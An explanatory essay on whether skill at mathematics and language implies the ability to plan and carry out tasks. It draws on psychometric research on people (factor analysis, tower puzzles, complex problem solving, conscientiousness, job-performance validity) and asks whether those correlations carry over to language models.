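# Does skill at mathematics and language imply the ability to plan and act? Evidence from people and AI systems

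## What the question asks and how it could be answered

Most people would expect someone who wins prizes in mathematics to be able to organise a project as well. Experience mostly supports this, because people's scores on almost all mental tests tend to rise and fall together, which psychologists call the positive manifold. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, now take many of the same tests. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) cites the technical reports on the models GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3, which list results on academic and professional exams, in GPT-4's case next to the scores of human candidates. A model with a prize-winner's scores may be unable to run a project, though a reader of these results can easily assume that it could. Whether it can depends on why the abilities go together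 in people, and on whether anything similar happens when a company trains a model.

### Test ability, planning and execution

Test ability is performance on short problems in mathematics, reasoning or language that have a checkable answer, such as an olympiad question, a passage with comprehension questions, or a series of numbers to continue. Each problem contains nearly everything the solver needs apart from background knowledge, and the work ends when the solver gives an answer.

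Organising a project takes more than skill at mathematics and language. Nau (2025), in *Lecture slides for Acting, Planning, and Learning*, distinguishes planning, which is deciding what actions to perform, from acting, which is deciding how to perform them.

Planning is choosing a sequence of actions in advance by working out what each would lead to. A later chapter of the *Lecture slides for Acting, Planning, and Learning* defines a planning domain mathematically as a finite set S of possible states of the world, a finite set A of actions, and a function γ, where γ(s, a) is the state that results from taking action a in state s. γ is undefined when an action is impossible in a state. Given a starting state s₀ and a goal, a plan is a sequence of actions a₁, a₂, …, aₙ, each possible in the state where it is taken, such that γ(s₀, a₁) = s₁, γ(s₁, a₂) = s₂ and so on, and the last state satisfies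 the goal.

A puzzle that the computer scientist Gerald Sussman described shows the definition at work. Three blocks stand on a table. Block C sits on top of block A, and block B stands by itself. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C, and the only permitted action is to move one block that has nothing on top of it. Three steps are enough:

1. Move C from A to the table.
2. Move B onto C.
3. Move A onto B.

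This simple-looking puzzle defeats a solver that works on the two halves of the goal one at a time. If it first gets A onto B, it must take A off again to put B onto C. If it first puts B onto C, it buries A under both blocks. The right first move is to put C on the table. This achieves neither half of the goal, so the solver has to look ahead to see why it helps.

The number of possible action sequences grows quickly as a person or computer plans further ahead. In *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, a review of the psychology of planning, Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues explain that K options at each of N steps give K to the power N possible sequences. Ten options at each of ten steps give ten billion, so people and computers alike have to ignore most of the possibilities.

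The same review notes that planning is hard to measure because it happens inside the head and only the resulting choices are visible. A commuter who changes trains at the right station may have compared routes that morning, or may be repeating what worked yesterday. Psychologists call a choice model-based if it comes from simulating the consequences and model-free if it comes from past reward, and both can produce the same behaviour. A correct plan is therefore weak evidence of planning if the person or AI system could have remembered it.

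Execution means carrying out a plan, which includes keeping track of the situation, acting, noticing errors, recovering from them and stopping at the right point. Researchers in automated planning usually call this acting. *The actor's view of automated planning and acting* (Ghallab, Nau and Traverso, 2014) describes a traveller going from Trento in Italy to Canberra in Australia. Before leaving, the traveller picks an intercontinental flight, works out how to reach the airport and buys some of the tickets. The traveller leaves much undecided, such as how to get from the terminal in Sydney to the Canberra bus, because it can't sensibly be settled from home. A delay in Hong Kong then makes the traveller miss the last connection and have to repair the plan on the way.

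Some jobs are hard only to plan or only to carry out. Ghallab and colleagues describe the car port at Bremen, which handles six million cars a year. The overall plan is simple and has six steps (unload, unpack, store, wait for an order, treat, deliver). The difficulty is in carrying it out when cars turn up damaged, storage areas become unavailable and trucks arrive late. Nau gives the opposite example of warehouse robots that follow bar-code stickers on the floor. The engineers made the building so predictable that very little can go wrong once the software has chosen a robot and a shelf.

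Planning and acting are not sharply separate, though. The traveller stuck in Hong Kong is carrying out one plan while making a new one. When a person or an AI system fails at a long task, an observer cannot tell from the failure alone whether the plan or its execution was bad.

### Three claims that the question runs together

"Imply" can mean at least three things here. The first is correlation, meaning that people who do better on tests of mathematics and language tend to be better at planning and execution. The second is requirement, meaning that one ability cannot work without the other, either as a matter of logic or because both rely on the same mechanisms. Some people hold that solving a hard mathematical problem is itself planning, which would be a logical requirement. The third is a shared effect of training, meaning that whatever process makes a system better at the tests also makes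 it better at planning and acting.

Each claim can be true while the others are false. Two skills can be correlated without one requiring the other. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman published correlations between schoolchildren's results in several subjects, and the children who did well in classics were also better at telling musical pitches apart, although translating Latin doesn't require a good ear. One skill can also require another without practice in the second being enough to teach the first. Long multiplication requires addition, but a child can practise addition for a year and still be unable to do long multiplication.

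The training claim matters most for AI, because developers choose what to train on and want to know what other abilities will result. A century of testing people bears mainly on the correlation claim, and evidence of a correlation does not settle what training does.

### Correlation, regression and factor analysis

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores move together. To calculate one, we first restate every score as its distance from the average, in units of the standard deviation, which is the typical size of such distances in the group. On an IQ scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, a score of 145 becomes +3. We then multiply each person's two restated scores and average the products across the group. The result, r, lies between −1 and 1. It is high when people who are above average on one test are above average on the other by a similar margin, and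 near zero when the scores have no straight-line relation.

Regression uses the correlation, r, to predict one ability from another. If a person is z standard deviations above average on one ability, the best straight-line prediction for the other is r × z standard deviations above average. For example, if the correlation between mathematics and planning were 0.5, a mathematician 3 standard deviations above average in mathematics (roughly the best of 740 people) would have an expected planning score 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 standard deviations above average, better than about 93% of people. The mathematician would be expected to be good at planning, but much less exceptional at it than at mathematics.

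People with the same mathematics score still differ in planning. Their planning scores have a standard deviation of √(1 − r²), here √0.75, or about 0.87, so knowing the mathematics score narrows the spread by only 13%. If the scores follow the usual bell curve, about two-thirds of such mathematicians will have planning scores between 0.63 and 2.37. Around 4% will be worse than average at planning, and another 4% will be at least as exceptional at planning as they are at mathematics. The same formula gives someone 3 standard deviations above average in planning an expected mathematics score of 1.5, so regression does not show which ability, if either, causes the other.

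With many tests there are many correlations, and factor analysis looks for a few underlying variables that would reproduce them. Sühr and colleagues write the simplest version as

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

Here Xᵢ is a person's score on test i, and αᵢ is a baseline for that test. The variable ξ is the person's position on the underlying factor, which nobody observes directly. The loading λᵢ is how strongly the score depends on the factor, and εᵢ is everything else that affects the score, including luck. If all scores are in standard-deviation units and the εᵢ terms are unrelated to each other and to the factor, the correlation between two tests should equal the product of their loadings.

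In Spearman's school data, multiplying the loadings of two measures gives a number close to their measured correlation. English has a loading of 0.80 and pitch discrimination 0.67, so the product is 0.54, which matches the measured correlation. The fit is worse for mathematics (0.75) and pitch, with a product of about 0.50 and a measured correlation of 0.45. Still, six loadings come close to reproducing fifteen correlations. Psychologists call the single dimension that accounts for the correlations among mental tests in this way the general factor, or g. It summarizes how people differ from one another, and Godfrey Thomson soon showed that the same pattern of correlations could arise without any single general ability.

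### Why the prediction stops at the edge of the population

A pocket calculator multiplies eight-digit numbers without error and would beat every human candidate on an arithmetic test, scoring at least 3 standard deviations above the human average. Although it cannot plan, the regression formula with the same correlation of 0.5 would predict from this score that it plans better than 93% of people.

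The sum and the arithmetic score are correct. The error is in the 0.5, which describes only the group of people it was measured in. People become good at arithmetic using a human brain, schooling and attention, any of which might also help them plan. A calculator uses circuits that only do arithmetic. *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2012) states the general rule that correlations require a population, and that neither correlations nor loadings carry over between populations as different as humans and machines.

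Dowe and Hernández-Orallo point out that simple programs can do well even at tasks with very high loadings on g in people, such as continuing a series. This answers the objection that arithmetic is a poor test because its loading is fairly low even in people, and that a better test would be harder for a simple program to pass. Their example is a student project described in *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003). The program had about 960 lines of code. It used keywords to identify the type of question, then tried standard patterns such as arithmetic progressions and Fibonacci series, or searched a word list. It averaged 96 over twelve IQ tests, against a human average of about 100. Its scores ranged from 59 to 112.5, and it did best on mathematical questions and worst on those that needed language or general knowledge. It had some help, because a person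 reformatted most of the questions first and it received the average mark for guessing on questions it could not take in, such as pictures. Still, a score of 96 would have been some evidence that a human applicant could organise a conference, and the program could not have organised one.

Psychologists call the condition that fails here measurement invariance. A test has it if two test-takers with the same underlying ability have the same chances of getting each score, whichever group they belong to. In symbols, F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y), where F is the distribution of scores X, ξ is the underlying ability, and g is the group, not the general factor. Sühr and colleagues argue that researchers must check for measurement invariance before they interpret a model's score as they would a person's. They compare skipping this check to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm, where the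 monitor may display a number even though the robot has no pulse.

The problem is practical as well as formal. Sühr and colleagues cite *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025), which reports experiments with questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. The models' rankings on the questionnaires did not match their behaviour in practical tasks, so the questionnaires failed a check of ecological validity, the requirement that scores generalise to real-world settings.

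The calculator example shows that inferring planning ability from test scores requires a further premise about how the system achieved those scores, and that premise needs its own evidence. None of this proves that language models cannot plan. They have a much broader range of abilities than a calculator, and they learned from text that people wrote, so the link between these skills in people may partly carry over to them.

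### Evidence that could decide the matter

A dissociation is a case in which one ability is present and another is missing or impaired. For example, a patient with a brain injury might still solve equations but be unable to plan a morning's errands. This could be because solving equations does not require planning, or because planning errands is harder and so is the first to suffer from mild damage to all abilities. A patient with the opposite pattern, who plans errands well but cannot solve equations, makes the second explanation much less plausible. Together, the two cases form a double dissociation, which counts heavily against the claim that either ability requires the other.

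It barely affects the other two claims. A correlation of 0.5 allows many exceptions, and an injury in an adult shows what an ability depends on once it has developed, which can differ from what the person needed to acquire it.

Many machines are skilled at mathematics or planning but not both. A calculator does arithmetic but cannot plan. The planning programs that Ghallab and colleagues discuss find paths through enormous sets of states, but most of them could not read a question from a mathematics exam. Even skill at planning in one field may not extend to another. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* describes a program that was a match for a chess champion but could not play checkers. So the claim that one skill requires the other is false for machines in general, at least for arithmetic and for planning in a narrow field. It could still hold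 for harder mathematics, or for systems that learn the way language models do.

Training one ability alone is the most direct test of the training claim. A researcher trains a model further on mathematics only, then compares its planning before and after with that of a copy that did not get the mathematics. If planning improves only in the trained model, the extra training caused the improvement. But a language model has already learned from a great deal of text about projects, recipes and journeys, so training on mathematics might bring out a planning ability it already had. If planning does not improve, more training or harder problems might still have improved it. The experiment also has no clean human version, because no child learns only mathematics.

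The remaining approach is to collect test scores and planning scores for many AI models and calculate the correlations, as psychologists do with people. There are enough models to do this, since Sühr and colleagues count more than 4,500 on a single public leaderboard. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo doubted that this could work, because machines have no natural population to sample from. A programmer can build a machine that fails the easy questions and passes the hard ones, and the range of existing machines changes quickly. Language models are more alike than machines in general, which weakens the objection somewhat, but a correlation among last year's models may still not hold for next year's. A correlation would also not show what caused it. Developers who can afford a larger model may also train it on both kinds of task, and the scores would then rise together even if neither ability improved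 the other.

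## How closely the abilities go together in people

In people, mathematical and verbal skill are closely linked, and the evidence for this is more than a century old. Their link with planning looks weaker, and researchers have measured it less well. The evidence on execution is mostly indirect and comes from personality questionnaires, school grades and performance at work.

### Mathematics and language

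In Spearman's school data of 1904, pupils who were good at mathematics were usually good at languages too. *Problem-Solving and Intelligence* (Hambrick, Burgoyne and Altmann, 2020) reprints his table, in which mathematics correlates 0.64 with English, 0.67 with French and 0.70 with classics. With a correlation of 0.64, a pupil who scores 2 standard deviations above average in mathematics would be expected to score about 1.3 standard deviations above average in English.

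Modern intelligence tests give somewhat lower correlations. In a Scottish sample that took the Wechsler scales, a set of short tests, arithmetic correlated 0.48 with vocabulary, 0.45 with comprehension and 0.55 with general knowledge. One possible reason is that Spearman used school results, and a pupil who works hard tends to do better in every subject.

All 55 correlations among the eleven Wechsler tests in that sample were positive. The lowest was 0.14, between repeating strings of digits and assembling puzzles, and the highest was 0.72, between vocabulary and general knowledge. Kovacs and Conway (2016) describe this pattern of positive correlations, known as the positive manifold, as the most replicated result in intelligence research. Researchers have proposed several competing explanations for it.

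Some test scores correlate more closely than others. John Carroll reanalysed more than 460 factor-analytic studies and arranged mental abilities in a hierarchy, with g at the top, a few broad abilities below it and many narrow ones at the bottom. The broad abilities include fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems that depend little on learned knowledge, and crystallised intelligence, which shows in vocabulary and general knowledge.

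Research on planning mostly compares it with fluid intelligence, which is commonly measured with Raven's Progressive Matrices. Each problem shows a 3×3 grid of patterns with the bottom-right one missing. The test-taker works out how the patterns change along the rows and columns, then picks the missing one from several options.

### Planning puzzles

Psychologists often measure planning with tower puzzles. In a simple version of the Tower of Hanoi, three disks of different sizes sit on the leftmost of three pegs. The solver has to move them all to the rightmost peg, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes seven moves. The first puts the smallest disk on the rightmost peg, where it must end up, but the third takes it off again to make room for the largest. As in Sussman's block puzzle, a solver who refuses to undo apparent progress gets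 stuck.

The Tower of London is a test of planning developed by the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice. The version in *Planning abilities of children* has a green, a red and a blue ball and three pegs that hold three, two and one balls. The child sees a picture of the target arrangement and tries to reach it in as few moves as possible. On each of the twelve problems, the child scores three points for solving it on the first attempt, two on the second and one on the third.

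This scoring gives some credit for learning from a failed attempt, which is closer to execution than to planning. The puzzles are also very small, since the three balls can be arranged on the pegs in only 36 ways. A person organising a conference has far more options and doesn't know all of them in advance.

People who do well on tower puzzles tend to do well on matrix reasoning tests. Shakeel and Goghari (2017), in *Measuring Fluid Intelligence in Healthy Older Adults*, gave both to 93 people over 65 and found that the scores correlated. In a sample that size, a correlation has to be about 0.2 or more to be statistically significant by the usual standard, so theirs was presumably at least that large.

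*Shorter planning depth and higher response noise during sequential decision-making* used a different kind of planning task to estimate how many steps ahead younger and older adults were thinking. This planning depth correlated 0.37 with one indicator of fluid intelligence and 0.32 with another. However, the older adults did worse on all three measures, so part of these correlations may reflect age. In an analysis that also included age group and speed, neither indicator predicted planning depth, but with only about fifty people, the study could easily have missed a modest link.

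### What unreliable tests do to a correlation

A test is reliable if it ranks people in much the same order each time they take it. Researchers can estimate this from a single sitting by splitting the problems into two halves and seeing how well people's scores on them agree. *Attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder and behavioural planning deficiencies in South African primary school children* reports a split-half reliability of 0.72 for a twelve-problem Tower of London, where 1 means no measurement error.

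Measurement error shrinks correlations, because luck on one test has nothing to do with luck on the other. The standard formula is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

If the true correlation between planning and fluid intelligence is 0.5, and the reliability is 0.72 for the tower test and 0.90 for the matrices, the observed correlation will be 0.5 × √(0.72 × 0.90), or about 0.40. Researchers can recover the true correlation by dividing the observed 0.40 by the same square root, which is about 0.80.

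Spearman invented this correction, and his own results show that it must be used with care. When he applied it to the correlation between intelligence and the ability to tell sensations apart, he got values close to 1, which few psychologists would accept today. A corrected correlation is also unsuitable for predicting how a person will do from their actual score, because that score still contains measurement error.

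### Which executive functions go with intelligence

Executive functions are the mental processes that control other processes. A widely used scheme has three of them:

- Inhibition is suppressing a habitual or distracting response. In the Stroop task, for example, people see the word "red" printed in green and have to respond to one colour while ignoring the other.
- Shifting is switching between tasks or ways of looking at a problem.
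- Updating is replacing what one is holding in mind as new information comes in.

People who are strong in one of these abilities are usually better than average in the others. *Binet's Error* reports correlations of 0.42 to 0.63 among the three, which suggests that they have something in common but are distinct enough to treat separately.

*Not all executive functions are related to intelligence* (Friedman, Miyake and colleagues, 2006) compared the three executive functions with fluid and crystallised intelligence in a sample of twins. Only updating predicted intelligence, and the researchers concluded that intelligence tests measure some parts of executive control better than others. The link with updating fits other research on working memory, the limited store in which people hold and process information. Hambrick and colleagues cite a large 1990 study in which estimates of working memory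 and reasoning ability correlated above 0.90.

This matters for execution because someone carrying out a plan has to resist distractions (inhibition) and change course when the situation changes (shifting). If these abilities have little to do with intelligence, a person can do very well on tests and be only average at both.

The separation may not hold at every age. *A unitary executive function predicts intelligence in children* (2012) reports that a single executive factor predicts children's intelligence. The laboratory tasks are also very short, and ignoring a misleading word for a second may have little in common with abandoning a failing project after three months.

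### A simulated town

The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner tried to study planning on a scale closer to that of a project. He and his colleagues simulated a small town called Lohhausen on a computer, and students with no special training ran it as mayor for ten simulated years. A mayor could change taxes, build housing and direct the town's watch factory, among many other things. Each decision affected other parts of the town, and the students had to work out these connections as they went.

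*Complex Problem Solving*, a review that Dörner co-wrote, reports that scores on conventional IQ tests did not predict how well the mayors did. The successful mayors stayed calm when the situation became difficult, and they switched easily between analysing details and looking at the town as a whole. Taken at face value, this would mean that intelligence tests are almost useless for predicting how well a person manages something large and unfamiliar.

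*The Impact of Symmetry* notes that performance in early simulations of this kind often had low correlations with other abilities, and that researchers later attributed this to design flaws and poor reliability. A long simulation could be unreliable because each student plays once and gets one result, and a single unlucky decision in the first year can affect the next nine. If the same student would have done quite differently in a second game, no test could predict the result well. The participants were also students, whose intelligence varies less than that of the general population, which lowers the correlations further.

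Unreliability can't be the whole explanation, though, because calmness predicted the scores, and it would not have predicted pure noise. But the calmness may have been partly a result of success, since a mayor whose town is thriving has less to get upset about.

Psychologists later built many other simulations. In the Tailorshop, a player runs a clothing company for twelve simulated months, making decisions about hiring, prices and advertising that affect sales and the company's value the following month. MicroDYN uses a series of tasks that take about five minutes each instead of one long game. In one task, the player tries out training methods on a handball team to learn which method affects which skill, then uses this to bring the team to a set level. The tasks use invented or uninformative labels so that prior knowledge helps little.

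Stadler and colleagues' 2015 meta-analysis, *Complex Problem Solving and Intelligence*, combined 47 studies with 13,740 participants. The average correlation between intelligence and performance in simulations of complex problems was 0.43. At that correlation, someone 3 standard deviations above average in intelligence would be expected to score about 1.3 standard deviations above average in the simulations. Knowing a person's intelligence score would narrow the spread of their likely simulation results by only about 10%.

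The correlation was higher for tests of reasoning than for broad intelligence tests. It was highest, at 0.72 after correction for unreliability, for simulations that use several separate systems, as MicroDYN does. Several short tasks give a fairer measurement than one long game, so 0.72 may be closer to the true correlation. But the correlation may also be high because a five-minute task in which the player works out which input affects which output closely resembles a reasoning test. The improvements in measurement may have removed some of what made Lohhausen resemble real management, such as unclear priorities and mistakes that harm the player years later.

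Researchers also disagree about whether the simulations measure anything that intelligence tests miss. Stadler and colleagues concluded that they do, because even the corrected correlations stayed below 1. Hambrick and colleagues suspect that a broad set of simulations and a broad set of ability tests would correlate very highly. They cite a study of 227 German university students in which MicroDYN had a loading of 0.60 on g, close to the 0.54 average for all the tests. Adding the simulations to g did not improve predictions of the students' grades. Among 560 high school students in Luxembourg, performance in simulations correlated 0.39 with school achievement, but only 0.15 after the researchers controlled for fluid intelligence.

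School achievement is an odd outcome to use here, however, because schoolwork rarely involves managing a changing situation over time. If the simulations do measure that ability, it should show up in tasks that require it.

### Diligence

Carrying out a long task takes persistence and organisation as well as ability. Personality psychologists group such traits under conscientiousness, which they usually measure with questionnaires. Stanek and Ones (2023), in *Intelligence-Personality Relations*, combined data from 345,165 people and found a correlation of 0.01 between overall conscientiousness and general mental ability. They corrected this figure for unreliability, so poor questionnaires are unlikely to explain it.

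The narrower traits within this average differ in how closely they go with general ability. Industriousness, or being hard-working and competent, correlated 0.32 with general ability, but more than nine-tenths of the people behind that figure came from a single American sample, Project Talent. Without it, as Stanek and Ones show in *Intelligence-Personality Relations Excluding Project Talent*, the correlation falls to 0.13. Project Talent was a representative sample, so its result deserves some weight, but it is one study that measured industriousness in one way. Persistence, perhaps the trait closest to finishing what one starts, correlated only 0.04 with general ability, and self-control 0.01.

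Overall conscientiousness has a slightly negative correlation with fluid intelligence (−0.14), and a liking for order has a stronger one (−0.32). In *Of Anchors & Sails*, Stanek and Ones discuss the idea that able people get by with less structure and so never develop a habit of it. They also suggest that tidiness can get in the way of more important goals, as when somebody cleans a desk to put off a harder job.

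Some negative correlations may come from how researchers find their participants. For example, a university might admit people on their grades, which depend on both ability and hard work. Applicants with modest ability get in only if they work hard, while very able ones can get in without much effort. Among admitted students, ability and hard work will then be negatively correlated, even if they are unrelated in the population.

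Conscientiousness matters for results that build up over a long time. *Academic Self-Concept Wins the Race* cites research by Meyer and colleagues in which conscientiousness correlated 0.28 with school grades but only 0.13 with standardised tests. A good grade often requires months of homework and preparation, so a test that takes a few hours misses some of the diligence that helps a person get through a term.

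### Performance at work

Employers have used ability tests for about a century, so there is much evidence on whether people with high scores do good work. Personnel psychologists call the correlation between test scores and job performance the test's validity. Studies usually measure job performance by a supervisor's rating. That rating depends on planning and execution, but also on job knowledge and getting along with colleagues, so it is only a rough measure of follow-through.

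The main dispute is about preselected samples. A company can rate only the people it has hired, and if it hired them partly for their test scores, they all have fairly high scores. Psychologists call this range restriction. If the correlation among all applicants is r, and the scores of those hired are only u times as spread out as the applicants' scores, the correlation among those hired is

r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

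With r = 0.5 and u = 0.6, this gives 0.33. Researchers can reverse the calculation to estimate the correlation among all applicants, but only if they know u, which many studies do not report.

In 1998 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter used corrections of this kind to estimate the validity of general ability tests at 0.51. In *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argued that earlier meta-analyses had systematically overcorrected, and lowered the estimate to 0.31. Overcorrection happens easily when researchers take u from the few studies that report it and apply it to all the others. Many studies test employees who were hired by other means. Their scores may be nearly as spread out as those of applicants, so there is little to correct.

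Critics replied that the lower figure depends on too many subjective decisions, including leaving some studies uncorrected. They have a point, because leaving a study uncorrected amounts to assuming that no selection took place. People who keep a job for years have usually gone through some selection, even if they never took a test for it.

Newer data suggest an even lower figure. Sackett, Demeke and colleagues (2023), in *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability*, collected 153 samples from this century with 40,740 people in total. The average correlation was 0.16 before any correction and 0.22 after corrections. The dispute over range restriction affects only the corrected figure.

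Ability tests also no longer rank as the best single predictor of job performance. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) discusses revised estimates in which structured interviews rank first. In these interviews, every applicant answers the same prepared questions, often about how they handled a difficult situation in the past. Their answers may show some of the follow-through that a reasoning test does not measure.

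### The correlations side by side

The table starts with how closely mathematics and language go together and ends with how closely test ability and follow-through do. The rows are only roughly comparable because the groups of people differ and some figures include corrections.

| What was compared | Correlation | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and English at school | 0.64 | Spearman's data, in Hambrick and colleagues |
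| Arithmetic and vocabulary | 0.48 | Wechsler scales, Scottish sample |
| Intelligence and managing a simulated system | 0.43 | 47 studies, in *Complex Problem Solving and Intelligence* |
| Fluid intelligence and planning depth | 0.32 and 0.37 | About fifty younger and older adults, in *Shorter planning depth and higher response noise during sequential decision-making* |
| General ability and job performance | 0.16 uncorrected, 0.22 corrected | Data from this century, in Sackett and colleagues; older corrected estimates are 0.31 and 0.51 |
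| General ability and industriousness | 0.13 without Project Talent, 0.32 with it | Corrected for unreliability, in Stanek and Ones |
| General ability and overall conscientiousness | 0.01 | Corrected for unreliability, in Stanek and Ones |

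## Why one person's abilities rise and fall together

Psychologists have argued for more than a century about why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. They have proposed that all tests depend on one general ability, that different tests use many of the same small processes, that developing one ability helps develop others, or that a few control processes limit performance on most tests. Genes, partner choice and schooling also contribute. The dispute matters for AI because each explanation relies on some feature of human minds or lives that a language model may lack.

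### One common cause

Spearman thought that every mental task draws on both a general ability, which he likened to a supply of energy, and an ability specific to that task. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this idea with a set of mediocre thermometers, whose readings rise and fall together because the same temperature affects them all.

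The theory makes a prediction about any four tests. If one factor produces all the correlations, each correlation is the product of two loadings. Then r₁₃r₂₄ and r₁₄r₂₃ both equal λ₁λ₂λ₃λ₄, so

r₁₃r₂₄ − r₁₄r₂₃ = 0

In Spearman's school data, classics correlates 0.70 with mathematics and 0.66 with pitch discrimination, and French correlates 0.67 with mathematics and 0.65 with pitch discrimination. If a single general factor, g, explained these correlations, 0.70 × 0.65 would equal 0.66 × 0.67. The products are close, at 0.455 and 0.442. Larger data sets fitted less well, because similar tests often correlated more closely than a single factor allowed. Spearman reluctantly accepted that groups of tests share further abilities, and Carroll's hierarchy includes these abilities below g.

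A bigger difficulty is that nobody has found the general ability. Researchers have suggested processing speed, working memory, brain size and the brain's capacity to change with experience as candidates. In *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006) accept that these play a major role in intelligence but note that none is generally accepted as the single cause. Brain size, for instance, correlates only about 0.4 with intelligence among adults, according to a figure cited in *A Gaggle of g's* (Tredoux, 2025).

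A machine's abilities would also rise and fall together if one resource limited them all. A faster processor, for example, speeds up both a computer's arithmetic and its route-finding. But it wouldn't enable a calculator to find routes, so a shared resource makes abilities rise together only in a system that already has them. A language model's size might be such a resource. If so, larger models would be better at both mathematics and planning, provided their training covered both.

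### Many small processes

In 1916 Thomson constructed test scores that contained no general factor, yet showed almost the same regular pattern of correlations that Spearman had taken as evidence for one. He later developed this into a theory in which the mind has a large pool of "bonds" and each test uses some of them. He kept the term vague enough that a bond could be a piece of knowledge, an inherited trait or a habit of thought.

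Suppose there are N bonds, and the strength of each varies across people independently of the others, with a variance of 1. A person's score on a test is the sum of the strengths of the bonds it uses. Test 1 uses a random fraction p₁ of the bonds, and test 2 uses a random fraction p₂.

1. Test 1 uses about p₁N bonds, so its scores have a variance of p₁N. The variance for test 2 is p₂N.
2. Any given bond has a chance of p₁p₂ of being in both tests, so the tests share about p₁p₂N bonds.
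3. Only the shared bonds make the scores vary together, so the covariance is also p₁p₂N.
4. The correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the standard deviations:

r = p₁p₂N / √(p₁N × p₂N) = √(p₁p₂)

For example, suppose the pool contains 1,000 bonds, of which a mathematics test uses 500 and a planning test uses 320. The expected overlap is 0.5 × 0.32 × 1,000 = 160 bonds, and the correlation is 160 / √(500 × 320) = 0.40. People who are good at mathematics will tend to be better than average at planning, even though the model contains only unrelated processes.

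The square root of p₁p₂ equals √p₁ × √p₂, which has the same form as Spearman's product of loadings. Tredoux, who sides with Spearman, therefore argues that Thomson only restated the general factor. In his view, a bond that can contribute to any test is already a small piece of general ability. He also objects that a complex problem has steps that depend on one another, and a sum of bonds leaves out whatever organises those steps. This objection is particularly strong for planning, since the right three moves in Sussman's block puzzle do not build the tower if they are made in the wrong order.

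Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck objected to the theory on the basis of data. Some very narrow tests have high loadings on g, although the theory suggests they should use few bonds. Scores for repeating digits forwards and backwards correlate only modestly, although the tasks look alike. Brain damage sometimes causes a very specific impairment, although the theory suggests it should cause a general one. Van der Maas and colleagues doubt that all these findings are robust, and they think some overlap is inevitable because probably no test can measure only one thing.

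If Thomson was right, the link between two abilities in a machine depends on how many parts they share. In the example, 160 of the 320 planning bonds also serve mathematics. Practice that strengthened every mathematics bond equally would therefore improve the planning score half as much as practice that strengthened every planning bond by the same amount. A language model uses one network for everything, so its abilities probably share some parts, but training could also produce separate parts for different tasks.

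### Abilities that help each other grow

A child with a good short-term memory finds it easier to develop good strategies, and good strategies make better use of short-term memory. Van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006 that help of this kind, which they call mutualism, is enough to produce the positive manifold. They took the mathematics from ecology, where biologists use it to describe species that benefit one another:

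dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

The left side is the speed at which ability i grows, and xᵢ is its current level. The constant aᵢ sets the pace of growth. Kᵢ is the level the ability would reach by itself, which depends on a person's biology and, in a later version of the model, on their environment. Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps ability i, and the sum covers all abilities except i. The first term alone gives an S-shaped curve that levels off at Kᵢ, and the second adds the help from the other abilities.

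Growth stops when the right side equals zero. Dividing by aᵢxᵢ and rearranging gives the final level:

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

Take just mathematics and planning, and let each help the other with a strength of 0.25. The solution is

mathematics = (K₁ + 0.25K₂) / 0.9375
planning = (K₂ + 0.25K₁) / 0.9375

A person with K₁ = K₂ = 3 ends up at 4.0 in both mathematics and planning. Someone with K₁ = 3.5 and K₂ = 3 reaches 4.53 in mathematics and 4.13 in planning, so the advantage in mathematics also raises planning. If K₁ and K₂ are uncorrelated across the population and have equal variance, the correlation between the two final abilities is 2 × 0.25 / (1 + 0.25²) = 0.47.

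Many weak links have the same effect as one strong link. Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with sixteen abilities each. The values of K were unrelated, and every Mᵢⱼ was 0.05. The abilities correlated about 0.5 with one another, and a single-factor model fitted the data well. The result held when some of the links were zero or slightly negative. In such a population, one person may score well because of an excellent memory and another because of a gift for language, so researchers looking for the biological basis of g would find nothing that all high scorers share.

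Researchers can test the theory by following people over time. Kievit, Lindenberger and colleagues (2017), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence*, gave vocabulary and matrix reasoning tests to 785 people aged 14 to 25, and retested 566 of them about a year and a half later. People who started with higher scores on either test improved more on the other. A model in which each ability helped the other fitted the data better than one in which only reasoning helped vocabulary or one in which changes in g drove both. Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, found the same pattern in 227 children aged six to eight.

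These studies are good evidence against the simplest common-cause theory, but nobody manipulated either ability, so something else, such as a good school, could have given pupils a large vocabulary and also sped up their progress in reasoning. Neither study measured planning, so we don't know how much planning and mathematics help each other. *Why Do Bi-Factor Models Outperform Higher-Order g Factor Models?* (2024) points out that network models of this kind allow one-way links, so planning could help mathematics without mathematics helping planning.

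Gilles Gignac objects that mutualism would make correlations between abilities grow during childhood, but the general factor is already stable from about the age of three. Van der Maas and Kees-Jan Kan have replied that his main premise is wrong.

A language model's abilities also grow during training. Learning to read well may help it learn mathematics from textbooks, as it helps a child. However, both terms of the growth equation contain xᵢ, so an ability that starts at exactly zero stays at zero. If the equation is taken literally, mathematics could speed up the growth of planning but could not start it. This follows from the growth curve the researchers chose and may not be true of people or language models.

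### Control processes as a bottleneck

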